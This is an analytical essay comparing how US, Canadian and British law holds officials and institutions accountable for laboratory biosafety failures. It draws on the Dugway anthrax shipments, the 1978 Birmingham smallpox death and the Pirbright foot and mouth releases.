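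The regulator had seen warning signs. Gregory Demske, chief counsel to the HHS inspector general, told Congress that in 2007 Dugway had shipped anthrax with a certificate stating that it was dead, although its own test had shown live spores (Federal News Network, 2015). In 2010, he said, it had shipped a vial containing more botulinum neurotoxin than the small amount exempt from the rules. The inspector general responded to Dugway's violations by sending letters with instructions to examine and correct its practices.

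By July 2015 the inspector general had investigated 16 cases at federal laboratories since 2002 and had never fined a federal agency. Demske argued that such a fine would only move money around within the government, at a net cost to taxpayers, and might not improve compliance. Private laboratories did face penalties. In 2005 a Maryland institute paid $150,000 for sending live spores to an unregistered research facility that had asked for dead cells. Demske's argument makes sense for agencies, but it would not apply to a personal fine on an official, who would pay with their own money. A named person could therefore be more useful in a government laboratory than in a company, because fining the government laboratory itself has so little effect.

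CDC both regulates select agents and runs laboratories that hold them. The inspector general closed five investigations of CDC laboratories after CDC showed it had improved its procedures, according to a CDC statement quoted by CBS News. *High-Containment Laboratories*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the select agent programme had no consistent written criteria for handling a laboratory's failure to kill a pathogen completely. The programme had referred some laboratories for enforcement over such failures, but not two 2014 incidents at HHS itself.

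The Army's investigators concluded that no individual or institution was directly responsible for the shipments of live anthrax, partly because nobody had a validated method for irradiating the spores or for checking that they were dead. Some damaged spores may also have repaired themselves later. The only way to be certain that a batch contained no live spores was to test all of it, which would use it up.

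The investigators also found that the laboratory's managers had not investigated accidents, had given quality control too few resources and had appointed a biosafety officer without making sure the officer was qualified. Some staff had manipulated the data behind the "death certificates" that accompanied the anthrax. The investigators traced this "culture of complacency" back to at least 2008. They could not establish that any of these failures had caused the shipments, but they recommended that the Army consider holding 12 people accountable: five leaders (including two former commanders of Dugway), four people with oversight duties and three technicians.

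The investigators could not work out whose failure had let the live spores through, so they asked who had failed to do their own job. This was a practical answer to the problem of many hands, and the same approach would suit a named official. Yet the executive summary does not mention Dugway's RO, and it describes the four oversight staff only as having failed to ensure compliance with Dugway's protocols and Army regulations.

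The report did name William King, who commanded Dugway as a colonel from July 2009 to July 2010 and had since become a brigadier general (Burns, 2016, *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*, Associated Press). The investigators accused him of deflecting blame and playing down the incidents under his command.

In November 2016 it emerged that the Army had reprimanded King (Air Force Times, *Army reprimands general over anthrax debacle*, 2016). A defence official said the reprimand would effectively end his career, since an officer who receives one cannot get another assignment. The Army had also disciplined a second soldier and had demoted nine civilians, suspended them or removed their supervisory duties. That makes 11 people, compared with the 12 in the report. Dugway's laboratories came under the command of another Army centre, in Maryland.

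CDC had meanwhile suspended Dugway's registration for all select agents in August 2015, after Army investigators found contamination outside the primary containment in one laboratory. The Army disciplined individuals as their employer. The discipline reached more senior people than most penalties for laboratory accidents do, but it came almost a decade after the first known warning and six years after King had left Dugway.

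### Enforcement in an ordinary year

Texas A&M and Dugway were exceptional. The Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual figures, for 2024, give a more typical picture. The programme had 230 registered entities at the end of the year and carried out 196 inspections. It suspended or revoked no registrations, and one entity started a corrective action plan. The programme referred one entity to the enforcement arm of APHIS, over inventory and record-keeping, and none to the HHS inspector general.

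The programme also notified the FBI of 14 security matters. Nine were losses of select agents, mostly errors in the records, and another was a suspected phishing email. The programme received 273 reports of releases, 83 of them from registered entities, and none of the releases made anyone ill.

The programme takes the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most entities follow the rules. That may be right, but a regulator that preferred to help laboratories correct their mistakes would produce similar numbers. Confidential reports are also rare, either because there is little to report or because few people use the hotlines. The inspectors general of the two departments received one report between them in 2024 and have received no more than five in any year since 2015.

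Newer figures include little about penalties. In June 2026 the Federal Select Agent Program (2026) published a summary for 2025 that measures how quickly the program sends laboratories their inspection reports. The summary covers 164 final reports, 88% of which were sent on time.

### What a Responsible Official stands to lose

In 2024, there was one referral among 230 entities. If the RO of a referred entity always received one fine at the basic individual maximum of $250,000, an RO's expected fine would be roughly $250,000 ÷ 230, or about $1,090 a year. At the inflation-adjusted maximum of $435,272, it would be about $1,890.

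That is a small sum for a senior professional, and the estimate is almost certainly too high. A referral only starts an investigation, which can end in a warning letter or no action. When someone does pay, the amount is usually far below the maximum, and no individual paid any of the 23 settlements. The 2024 referral went to the Agriculture Department, so the HHS limit is only a stand-in.

This estimate could be too low, because the maximum applies to each violation and an RO blamed for several could owe more than one fine. There were also few referrals in 2024, whereas the programme has made up to seven a year since 2015. Seven referrals among 230 entities would raise the estimate to about $13,200 at the adjusted maximum. But more referrals make little difference if the government never fines the individual, and judging by the published settlements, the expected personal fine is close to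 zero.

Even organisations pay little on average. The 23 settlements total about $147,000 a year from 2004 to 2022, or roughly $640 a year for each of 230 entities. Some settlements from the later years may be missing, but only a great many more would make this a large cost for a university.

ROs risk more than fines. Losing federal approval to handle select agents would end the job, and probably a career built on such work. An employer can also dismiss or demote an RO, and a public scandal can make the next job hard to find. These risks can easily outweigh the fine. If an RO earning $150,000 a year had a 1% annual chance of losing the job and spending a year out of work, the expected cost would be $1,500 a year, before counting any damage to reputation. No good figures exist for the real chance. The programme approved 46 changes of RO in 2024 but did not publish the reasons, and most were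 probably routine departures.

The risk of losing the job can also discourage an RO from reporting violations. The employer decides whether the RO keeps the job, and the rules do not forbid retaliation, so an RO who finds an unapproved experiment may have more to fear from telling the regulator than from keeping quiet, at least until someone outside the laboratory finds out.

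## Canada's biological safety officer and licence holder representative

In Canada, two people divide the work that the Responsible Official does in the US. A biological safety officer (BSO) with scientific knowledge monitors the laboratory, and since March 2026 a licence holder representative has dealt with the regulator on the organisation's behalf. The BSO has no legal power to stop an experiment. The representative may use the licence holder's powers but is not required to.

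The Canadian system covers many more laboratories than the US select agent programme. Canada had 1,052 active licences in 2024 (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*), while the US programme had 230 registered entities. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act applies to common disease-causing organisms as well as to possible weapons, and sorts them into risk groups. Risk Group 2 pathogens can make people seriously ill but are unlikely to, and treatments exist. Risk Group 4 pathogens, such as Ebola virus, are likely to cause serious disease, spread readily and usually have no effective treatment. About 93% of the licences were for Risk Group 2, so the typical biological safety officer works somewhere much less dangerous than a select agent laboratory.

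### Section 36 and the BSO's qualifications

Under section 36 of the Act, an applicant must designate a BSO before the Minister of Health may issue a licence. The designation and the BSO's legal duties take effect when the person gives the Minister written consent or starts to act as BSO, whichever comes first.

A licence holder keeps its own obligations after designating a BSO, so a university cannot defend itself against a charge by saying its BSO was responsible. If the BSO leaves, the licence holder must designate a replacement without delay and tell the Minister, but it does not have to explain the departure.

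Section 8 of the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015) requires a biological safety officer (BSO) to know the relevant legislation and to have knowledge of microbiology and of biosafety and biosecurity practice that suits the risks of the licensed work. A BSO needs a government security clearance only for access to the parts of a laboratory that hold the most sensitive agents. The US government, by contrast, vets every responsible official (RO) for security but requires almost no expertise.

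An individual who applies for a licence may serve as their own biological safety officer. That may be sensible for a very small laboratory, but it removes the check by a second person.

### What the BSO does

Section 9 of the Regulations lists the BSO's functions. The BSO checks that licence applications are accurate and complete, arranges and documents training, carries out periodic inspections and audits, helps write the biosafety manual, and helps with internal investigations of accidents. The BSO also communicates with the Minister on the licence holder's behalf.

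The BSO must warn the licence holder in writing only after the person at fault has failed to correct the problem, but other rules require staff to inform the BSO earlier. Staff must tell the BSO before they arrange to import, export, receive or transfer a pathogen. They must also notify both the BSO and the licence holder in writing whenever they intend to make a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or more resistant to treatment. In Canada, the US professor in the earlier example, who began to make plague bacteria drug-resistant without telling the RO, would have broken this rule as soon as the work began. But the rule requires only notice, and the BSO has no right to refuse permission.

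The BSO must report directly to the regulator only when staff discover a pathogen that the licence does not cover or when a shipment of a particularly sensitive agent is more than 24 hours late. The Government of Canada requires the licence holder to report accidental releases, infections and thefts. However, the Minister can order a BSO to hand over any relevant information under the BSO's control, so the regulator can obtain an internal warning even if the employer would prefer to keep it private.

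Withholding records or locking the BSO out of a laboratory would clearly breach the ban on obstruction, which is a condition of every licence. Ignoring the BSO's advice probably would not, since the BSO could still give it. Dismissing a BSO for writing a critical report is harder to classify, and the sections on BSOs do not cover dismissal.

### Whether the BSO can stop work

The Regulations let the BSO demand records but give the BSO no express power to halt an experiment, close a room or withdraw a scientist's access. The RO also has no express power to halt an experiment, but has authority to act for the organisation. The BSO may speak for the licence holder only when communicating with the Minister.

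An organisation can fill this gap through its own policies. A policy at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia lets the institutional biosafety committee immediately suspend a researcher's biosafety permit or use of hazardous material. The same policy gives the vice-president for research "full legal and financial responsibility" for the university's pathogen licences. The vice-president also appoints the BSO and must make sure that the biosafety programme has adequate resources.

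In this arrangement, a senior person who controls funds is accountable for the licence, and an expert with less authority monitors the work. This resembles what people usually mean by an accountable executive, but the Act does not require it. The Minister could probably impose something similar on a particular laboratory, because section 18 allows any licence condition that the Minister considers appropriate to protect the public.

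Section 43 gives government inspectors the power that the BSO lacks. An inspector who reasonably believes that a laboratory is breaking the rules, or is likely to, can order any measure needed to correct or prevent the breach. The order applies even while the Minister reviews it. If the laboratory refuses, the inspector can carry out the measure at the licence holder's expense. If the danger is serious and imminent, the Minister can suspend a licence immediately by telling the licence holder orally. A BSO whose managers will not listen could therefore get dangerous work stopped by calling an inspector, although this is not one of the BSO's listed functions.

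### The amendments of 26 March 2026

The division of labour between BSOs and licence holders had caused problems before Parliament amended the Act. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act and Regulations Framework* (2022) recommended that the agency define the two roles clearly, although it also reported that stakeholders found their responsibilities clear. The agency accepted the recommendation and promised a legislative review that would consider whether licence holders needed representatives.

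The Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) created the role of licence holder representative in a new section 36.1. The requirement covers both new applications and existing licences, so organisations that already had a licence had to give the Minister their representative's name without delay. The licence must name both the representative and the biological safety officer.

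Under the Public Health Agency of Canada's guide to the roles, the licence holder or its representative designates the BSO. The BSO also sends inspection findings and written warnings to the same people. A BSO may therefore have to report a breach to the person who chose them and can replace them. The two roles still overlap, because both the BSO and the representative speak to the regulator for the licence holder.

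The amendments also changed the BSO's duties. Until 25 March 2026, section 36 provided that the BSO "may exercise the powers and shall carry out the functions" in the Regulations, according to the Government of Canada's archived text. The BSO now "must" do both. The only express power is to demand records, so a BSO who needs records to do the job must now demand them.

Oddly, the BSO must use every power available but has hardly any, while the representative can choose whether to use the licence holder's full powers. If legislators had wanted one of them to prevent accidents, they would have given that person both the BSO's duty and the representative's powers.

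New residency rules apply to both. The Minister may issue or renew a licence only if the BSO, and the representative or individual licence holder, ordinarily live in Canada. An organisation must also have been incorporated or formed there. If any of them stops meeting the rule, the Minister may suspend or revoke the licence, so a BSO who moved to Seattle and worked remotely could put a laboratory's licence at risk without doing anything unsafe. The laboratory would usually have time to find someone else, because the Minister must first give it a chance to respond, and the decision normally takes effect 31 days after the laboratory receives notice. In urgent circumstances, the Minister can vary a licence for up to 90 days even if the residency rules are not met.

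Requiring the BSO and representative to live in Canada keeps them within easier reach of inspectors and courts, but not necessarily near the laboratory. Unlike the US rule on physical presence, the requirement would allow a BSO in Vancouver to cover a laboratory in Halifax, about 4,400 kilometres away.

Parts of the reform have yet to take effect. The Public Health Agency of Canada explained in May, in *New Amendments to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026), that some provisions would need regulations first. The Government of Canada's June 2026 text of the Act separates the provisions in force from those not yet in force.

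| Change | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licence holder representative | In force |
| Residency rules | In force |
| BSO "must" exercise powers | In force |
| Duty to report incidents on reasonable suspicion, where the test used to be reasonable belief | In force |
| Higher maximum sentences for several offences | In force |
| Administrative monetary penalties and compliance agreements | Not in force |
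| Duty to report further kinds of incident involving high-risk agents | Not in force |
| Duty on high-risk laboratories to disclose foreign funding and control | Not in force |
| Offence of passing sensitive information to a foreign entity or terrorist group | Not in force |

### Fines without a prosecution

The administrative monetary penalties will matter most to BSOs and representatives, because they will let the regulator fine people without going to court. The maximum will be C$50,000 for an individual and C$250,000 for an organisation, and each day a violation continues will count as a separate violation. The Minister may also publish the violator's name, which could do more harm than the fine to a professional whose career depends on being trusted with safety.

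Anyone facing a penalty of $5,000 or more will be able to ask for a compliance agreement, in which they promise to follow the rule and the Minister may reduce or cancel the penalty. If a BSO breaks an agreement that cancelled a $40,000 penalty, the amount owed can rise to twice the original penalty, or $80,000, because the usual $50,000 maximum does not apply. A due diligence defence, which is available against the original violation, will not be available for breaking the agreement.

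Before any of this can happen, regulations must specify which breaches count as violations. The Act limits these mainly to breaches of duties about information, records, designations and cooperation with inspectors. The regulations could therefore include a BSO's failure to pass on required information, but not a manager's failure to take reasonable precautions against an infection, which could only be dealt with by prosecution.

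### Who can be convicted

Most offences in the Act apply to "every person", so a prosecutor can charge whoever broke the rule, including a BSO who neglected their own functions. For breaches involving Risk Group 2, the general maximum is a $250,000 fine, six months in prison, or both. For anything more dangerous, it is a $1 million fine, five years in prison, or both. A person who endangers the public by failing to take all reasonable precautions can go to prison for up to five years, or ten if they showed wanton or reckless disregard for others' safety.

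Section 63 extends an organisation's guilt to directors, officers and agents who were involved in the offence. The broadest kind of involvement it covers is probably acquiescence, which can include knowing what was happening and letting it continue. The organisation does not have to be charged or convicted first.

A representative who uses the licence holder's powers would probably count as its agent. The BSO's position is less certain. A BSO who deals with the Minister on the licence holder's behalf may be its agent for that purpose, but having "officer" in a job title does not make someone an officer of the organisation in the legal sense.

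Section 64, conversely, makes the employer liable for its employees' offences. An employer that knew of the offence cannot escape liability by proving due care.

Section 59 contains the general due diligence defence, which protects individuals as well as organisations. The defence is not available for intentional release, reckless disregard or false information, or for knowingly working without a licence, obstructing or misleading an inspector, or handling a prohibited agent such as smallpox virus. All these offences require knowledge, intention or recklessness, so someone guilty of one could hardly have taken every care to avoid it. The exceptions therefore take little protection away from an honest manager.

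### A warning that management ignores

Suppose a hospital laboratory grows tuberculosis bacteria, which belong to Risk Group 3. Its licence requires staff to work in a safety cabinet whose airflow protects them from infection. On 1 March the biological safety officer (BSO) finds that the cabinet has failed its airflow test and tells the laboratory supervisor, who keeps using it. On 8 March the BSO reports this in writing to the licence holder representative, a hospital vice-president, who decides that the repair can wait for the next budget and does not reply. On 7 May a technician tests positive for tuberculosis.

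The supervisor is the easiest to prosecute because the supervisor knowingly breached a licence condition. The hospital would also struggle to defend itself. Under section 64 it would have to prove that it did not know about the offence, but the vice-president had been told in writing 60 days before the technician's test. Each day of a continuing offence can count as a separate offence, so the hospital could in theory face 60 charges for that period alone.

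The vice-president could be convicted under section 63, because reading a warning and letting the work continue looks very much like acquiescence. The defence might argue that the vice-president postponed the repair without accepting that staff would keep using the broken cabinet. That argument would be stronger if the BSO's letter had mentioned the fault but not the supervisor's decision to carry on. If a court found reckless disregard for the technician's safety, the maximum sentence would be ten years and the due diligence defence would be unavailable.

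The case would be harder to prove if the vice-president had never opened the letter, since it is difficult for someone to acquiesce in something they don't know about. A British prosecutor could argue neglect instead.

The BSO is in the safest position. The letter shows that the BSO carried out the duty in section 9, and it would be the main evidence for a due diligence defence. An oral warning would have breached the duty to write and left no proof of the conversation. The BSO could still get into trouble later by helping to hide the problem, for example by assuring the regulator that the cabinet worked.

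The letter is also unusually easy for a prosecutor to use. The hospital must report the technician's infection to the Minister, but section 16 generally prevents prosecutors from using that report against the hospital, so that laboratories are not afraid to report accidents. This protection covers only information provided under the Act's incident-reporting sections. It does not cover a BSO's internal warning about a broken cabinet, which an inspector can order the hospital to produce. The protection also does not apply if the prosecution alleges reckless disregard, and the ignored letter would be good evidence of that.

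None of this would have helped the technician before 7 May. The BSO had no power to close the cabinet and no duty to send the regulator a copy of the letter. The warning could work only if the vice-president feared the consequences of ignoring it, so a sensible BSO might quote section 63 in the letter.

If the regulations make full use of the new penalties, the BSO could be fined up to $50,000 for failing to write the letter. The vice-president could not receive the same kind of fine for ignoring it, because the regulations cannot extend these penalties to failing to act on a warning. The vice-president could still be prosecuted, but prosecution is slower and requires more proof, so the regulator would find it easier to punish the BSO, who has the least power over the cabinet.

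### Inspections, accidents and penalties

In most Canadian laboratories, the biological safety officer's own inspections matter more than the government's. The Public Health Agency of Canada found in 2022 that it could inspect only 6% of Risk Group 2 licences a year. At that rate, inspecting each one once would take more than 16 years, and a Risk Group 2 licence lasts at most five. Laboratories with Risk Group 3 or 4 pathogens are inspected at least once during each licence, or every one to three years.

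The inspections that do take place seldom find serious problems. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Biosecurity Program 2019-2020 to 2024-2025* (2026), 99% of the compliance issues identified were minor, and laboratories corrected them on time. The published summary is partly redacted and gives no figures for prosecutions or for suspended or revoked licences, so it offers little help in judging whether managers have reason to fear section 63. The new monetary penalties were still not in force in June 2026, so their use cannot have deterred anyone.

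Canada publishes much better information about accidents. Tran and colleagues recorded 71 confirmed exposures to pathogens or toxins in 2024, affecting 132 people. One led to a confirmed infection and two to suspected infections. The rate was 67.5 exposures per 1,000 licences, compared with an average of 55.5 from 2016 to 2023, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Laboratories could give several causes for each exposure. They cited human factors, such as mistakes and cut corners, in 62% of cases, and management and oversight in 28%. Management and oversight problems include poor supervision and a lack of audits, which a BSO with enough time and support should catch. But the laboratories identified the causes themselves, and a BSO who helps investigate may hesitate to blame their own audits or the managers who receive the report.

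The differences between sectors are also hard to interpret. Private companies held about half of all licences but reported only six of the 71 exposures. Public health laboratories reported 11 exposures with 42 licences. Companies may do safer work, handle pathogens less often, or report fewer of their accidents. A count of reported exposures cannot distinguish between these explanations, and inspectors have few chances to find out because they visit Risk Group 2 laboratories infrequently.

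Independence is also a problem when the government runs the laboratory. The National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, which dismissed two scientists in January 2021 after a security investigation, is part of the Public Health Agency of Canada, which also issues pathogen licences. A BSO there who gave up on management and went to the regulator would be appealing to another branch of the same employer. The agency has recognised the general risk. It says its 2019 audit of the biosecurity programme examined procedures for dealing with threats to the programme's impartiality.

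## British licence-holder duties and the laboratory releases that tested them

In Britain, the main legal duty to contain a dangerous animal pathogen falls on the licence holder, which is usually the institution. The licence holder must appoint competent advisers but, unlike US and Canadian law, the licence does not require it to name one official who answers for compliance. Managers and staff can still commit offences under more general laws, though a prosecutor normally has to work out afterwards who was at fault.

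### What the licence demands

Article 10 of the *Specified Animal Pathogens Order 2008* reads in full, "No person may contravene a licence condition imposed on that person." The words "imposed on that person" tie each condition to the licence holder. If a technician at a licensed institute leaves a contaminated valve open, the institute has breached its licence, but the technician probably has not. The ban on unlicensed possession is wider, so a scientist who knowingly kept an unlicensed virus in a freezer could be personally guilty.

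The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, issues the licences and inspects the laboratories. According to HSE's guide for licence holders, *The containment and control of specified animal pathogens* (2024), individuals rarely hold licences. Someone with the power to act for the organisation must sign the application, but the organisation remains responsible for meeting the licence conditions.

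The first condition, on management, requires the licence holder to write a policy, set out the resources it needs and check whether it works. The licence holder must also appoint one or more "competent persons" to help it comply, unless this would be inappropriate. It must make sure there are enough of them, with enough time and means, for the risks involved.

Breaching any licence condition without lawful authority or excuse is an offence under the Animal Health Act 1981. An organisation that appoints a safety adviser but gives them too little time to do the job is therefore breaking the criminal law. The British rules protect the adviser's budget better than the Canadian rules do, but they don't protect the adviser from dismissal.

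The competent person only advises. HSE accepts an outside consultant if the organisation has nobody suitable, whereas the US government does not let consultants stand in for a Responsible Official. A single laboratory with one lower-risk pathogen may rely on its lead scientist for advice, as long as somebody independent reviews the work. A safety committee can help the competent person but cannot replace them.

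The guide does recommend naming people for particular tasks. When an inspection or accident reveals a problem, the organisation should assign each repair to a specific person with a deadline. This makes it easy to see who failed to carry out a repair, such as mending a filter, but is less useful for finding out who decided there was no money for it.

HSE's inspectors can serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for correcting a breach, or a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that may seriously harm animals. A prohibition notice can take effect immediately, and the recipient has 21 days to appeal.

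### Biological safety officers

Most British laboratories also have a biological safety officer, who trains staff, advises on risks and checks procedures. Sir Bill Callaghan, a former chair of the Health and Safety Commission, reviewed the rules for the government after the 2007 release at Pirbright. In *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens* (2007), he reported that every laboratory now seemed to have such an officer and welcomed plans to make the role a recognised profession.

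The officer's legal position was less clear, because three sets of rules put the main duty on different people. The regulations on hazardous substances, which protect workers from human pathogens, put it on the employer. The regulations on genetically modified organisms put it on the person carrying out the work. The animal pathogens order of the time licensed an individual to possess the pathogen. A laboratory that modified a virus dangerous to both people and animals could fall under all three, and Callaghan thought this was likely to cause confusion.

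None of these duties fell on the biological safety officer as such. The *Sixth Report* of the House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee, published in June 2008, quotes official guidance that calls recruiting a biological safety adviser "pivotal". The guidance allows managers to delegate tasks such as risk assessment, but not their responsibility for managing health and safety. The Wellcome Trust, a research charity, suggested writing the officer's role into the regulations, and the MPs recommended formal accreditation.

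Accreditation would have made officers better qualified without giving them any power over managers. The current licence conditions similarly let a biological safety adviser serve as the competent person but hold the organisation responsible for what it does with the advice.

### Consent, connivance and neglect

Section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes directors, managers, secretaries and similar officers liable if their organisation breaks health and safety law with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. It is the best-known British clause of this kind. For the more serious offences, officers can go to prison for up to two years. Under section 7, employees at any level commit an offence if they fail to take reasonable care for their own or other people's safety.

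Consent, connivance and neglect in section 37 describe different degrees of involvement. Officers consent if they know what is happening and agree to it. In *Huckerby v Elliott* (1970), the court described connivance as knowing about an offence, letting it continue and saying nothing. Neglect means failing to perform a duty, and it can cover officers who did not know about the offence but should have found out.

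Section 68 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* uses the same three words for offences involving the security of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It covers more people than section 37, because it applies to officers and also to any employee in charge of the premises or of access to the dangerous substance. It had no pending amendments in July 2024.

Suppose the police order a university to fit a lock to a freezer of listed toxins within a month, and the university misses the deadline. A finance director who knew of the order and chose to delay the purchase consented to the offence. A head of department who knew about the delay and kept quiet connived in it. If the director of buildings never opened the police letter, that looks like neglect. Under section 68, the laboratory manager who controls the freezer could also be guilty, even without a senior post, but would have a good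 answer to a charge of neglect after asking for the lock and being refused.

The same laboratory manager would probably fall outside section 37. In *R v Boal* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that, under a similar clause in a fire safety law, an assistant general manager left in charge of a London bookshop was not a "manager" unless he had real power over company policy. Most biological safety officers have no such power. Section 37 is therefore aimed at the people who control money and policy, while section 68 also covers whoever runs the laboratory day to day.

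Neither section covers every kind of laboratory accident. Section 68 deals with security offences, so a leaking pipe alone would not fall under it. The law containing it applied to around 400 laboratories in 2008, according to the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee. Section 37 covers breaches of health and safety law, including the rules on hazardous substances and genetically modified organisms. It does not cover a breach of an animal pathogen licence, which is an offence under the Animal Health Act. The 2008 Order has no clause similar to section 37.

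This matters most for foot and mouth virus, which devastates livestock but poses almost no danger to laboratory staff. A manager who neglects a human pathogen can share the organisation's guilt under section 37, but one whose neglect lets foot and mouth virus escape may be harder to prosecute, even though the escape could cost farmers far more.

### Birmingham, 1978

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died in September. The Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee describes hers as Britain's last fatal case of the disease. Professor Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, had killed himself a few days before she died.

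An official inquiry led by the microbiologist Reginald Shooter concluded that the virus had come from Bedson's laboratory, probably through a service duct. HSE prosecuted the university under the Health and Safety at Work Act. The defence disputed that the virus could have travelled through the duct, and in 1979 the magistrates acquitted the university.

No court therefore held anyone responsible for Parker's death. Section 37 was already in force, but it makes officers liable only when their organisation has committed an offence, so no university officer could be convicted under it after the acquittal. It is also easier to identify the laboratory a virus came from than to prove how the virus got out, and a criminal court may need proof of both.

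The smallpox case shows that the public can blame an individual long before a court considers the institution's part. Bedson never had the chance to defend himself. A formal list of what the head of a laboratory controls and what the university controls would help to separate a scientist's mistakes from decisions about buildings and money. Everyone knew who ran the smallpox laboratory, so the case does not show what happens when responsibility is unclear.

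### Pirbright, 2007

On 3 August 2007 tests confirmed foot and mouth disease in cattle on a Surrey farm near the Pirbright laboratories. The strain was not thought to be circulating in nature, but both of the main organisations at Pirbright had been using it. By the end of September the disease had been confirmed at eight premises. The authorities slaughtered 2,160 animals, and early estimates put the cost at more than £100 million.

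Responsibility for the site was divided. Iain Anderson, who led the government's review of its response to the outbreak, describes the arrangement in *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (2008). The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), a public research funder, owned the site and leased it to the Institute for Animal Health, which sublet part of it to Merial, a vaccine company. The environment department, Defra, licensed and inspected both laboratories.

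The two laboratories shared a drain. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (2007), another review for the government, led by the infectious disease expert Brian Spratt, describes how waste was treated. The institute used small amounts of virus, while Merial grew it in batches of 6,000 litres. Each treated its liquid waste with chemicals, but at Merial's scale some live virus was likely to survive. The waste then ran through underground pipes to a plant operated by the institute, which added caustic soda and held the liquid for 24 hours to kill any remaining virus.

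This was safe only if nothing leaked on the way. Some of the pipes were perhaps 50 years old, and an inspection found defects in pipes and manholes. The most likely explanation was that virus seeped into the soil and vehicles carried contaminated mud towards the farm. Spratt could not prove this, or establish for certain which laboratory the virus came from.

| Organisation | What it controlled | What it knew or did |
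|---|---|---|
| BBSRC | Owned the site and sponsored the institute | Set up governance that failed to reduce the risks |
| Institute for Animal Health | Ran the final treatment plant; had most of the pipes on its land | Its biological safety officer seemed unaware that live virus was likely to be in Merial's waste |
| Merial | Produced most of the virus; sent about 20 cubic metres of waste a day to the drain | Its site director accepted that the waste probably contained live virus |
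| Defra | Licensed and inspected both laboratories; paid for much of the institute's work | Its inspector knew live virus was likely to enter the drain but trusted the final treatment |

The institute, Merial and Defra had discussed replacing the pipes for several years, but nobody had provided the money. This was an example of the problem of many hands, because responsibility for the virus passed from one organisation to another as it moved along the drain.

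Afterwards, each organisation could say that another was responsible. Merial stressed that it did not release water from the site but passed its treated waste to the institute, which treated it again and released it (company statement in The Dairy Site's *Merial acknowledge the interim report issued by the HSE today*). HSE's investigators thought that live virus had probably entered the drain from Merial. But they also found that the company had met its duty to treat its waste first, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published*. A Defra official told the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee that Defra issued the licences but that the site's management was responsible for biosecurity. Hilary Benn, the minister in charge of Defra, told all four organisations to correct their weaknesses, according to The Cattle Site's *Publication Of Reports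 Into Foot And Mouth Outbreak In Surrey*.

### A name on the licence

Anderson reports that the institute's site director held the licence, with advice from a biosecurity officer. The Order in force at the time licensed individuals, so Pirbright already had a version of the named responsible person when the virus escaped.

Naming a responsible person did little good because the site director could not run Merial's factory or make the research council and Defra pay for new pipes. In March 2007, about four months before the outbreak, the director of the Pirbright laboratories wrote to Defra's Chief Veterinary Officer. In the letter, which Spratt quotes, the director described the laboratories as "old and in urgent need of replacement" and conceded that they could not keep risks as low as similar European laboratories did. The warning reached a senior official at the regulator, and work continued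 in the same buildings.

The two laboratories' safety officers had opposite weaknesses. The institute's officer had a team of five and reported to the director, which is close to what a regulator might ask for, but he apparently didn't know about the virus in Merial's waste. Merial's site director, who was also its lead biological safety officer, did know, but he also had to run the factory. The quality manager who shared the safety role spent about a tenth of his time on it. Spratt recommended that Merial separate the roles of site director and safety officer so that commercial pressure would not affect safety decisions.

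Callaghan concluded that the site lacked a "controlling mind", an individual or governing body with ultimate responsibility for the biosecurity of the whole site. He insisted that top managers must be accountable and rejected the idea that the work's national importance meant the regulator should share the risk.

He also wanted to abolish licences for animal pathogens. He argued that a licensed laboratory may assume the regulator has accepted responsibility for its safety, whereas a laboratory that must write its own risk assessment knows that it is responsible. His argument has some merit, since Defra's inspector knew about the virus in the drain and did not formally raise the risk with his superiors. But a regulator can withdraw a licence, and that power proved useful at Pirbright.

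Defra renewed Merial's licence on 6 November 2007, on condition that the company and the institute agreed how to share information about the drain. On 19 November a faulty valve at Merial again released live virus into the drains, but they had been repaired and contained it. The two organisations had not made the agreement, and the institute told Anderson it had not known that Merial had restarted production. Defra suspended Merial's licence on 20 November and did not restore it until February 2008, after the minister had insisted on seeing the agreement in place.

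Other penalties were weak. The maximum fine for breaching a licence was £5,000, and local trading standards officers, who mostly deal with consumer law, were responsible for prosecutions. As far as Callaghan knew in December 2007, nobody had been prosecuted for breaching an animal pathogen licence, although officers in Surrey were considering a case over the August release. Defra had worried about biosecurity at the institute before the outbreak, but had responded by issuing shorter licences.

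The government accepted Callaghan's recommendations but carried out only some of them. HSE took over inspection and enforcement in 2008. The plan for one set of rules on human and animal pathogens failed because of the powers of the Scottish and Welsh governments and differences between the underlying Acts, according to HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens*. Licensing therefore continued, and HSE has issued the licences since April 2015, as its *Specified Animal Pathogens and SAPO Licensing Requirements* explains.

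The licence now reflects one lesson from the drain by requiring a holder that shares premises to make written arrangements to cooperate with the other occupants, including those without a licence. This puts a duty on each organisation but does not require them to choose one person with authority over the whole site.

### Pirbright again, 2012 to 2013

The institute, by then called the Pirbright Institute, ran experiments on how foot and mouth disease spreads between cattle. The ventilation system kept air pressure low in the animal rooms so that air flowed in but not out. Its automatic controls also created air currents that could spoil the results.

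Scientists, technicians and engineers therefore overrode the controls, replacing them with crude manual ones in November 2012 and turning off part of the system in January 2013, according to 6 Pump Court. The protective difference in pressure failed both times. No virus was found to have escaped from the site.

During the first experiment, no effective alarm warned the staff in the animal room. Farmers Weekly's *Pirbright fined for foot-and-mouth trial failings* reported that the November failure was discovered only when investigators looked into the one in January. HSE complained about planning as well as air pressure. An HSE spokesman said the institute should have assessed any change in procedure and agreed it in advance with HSE and Defra.

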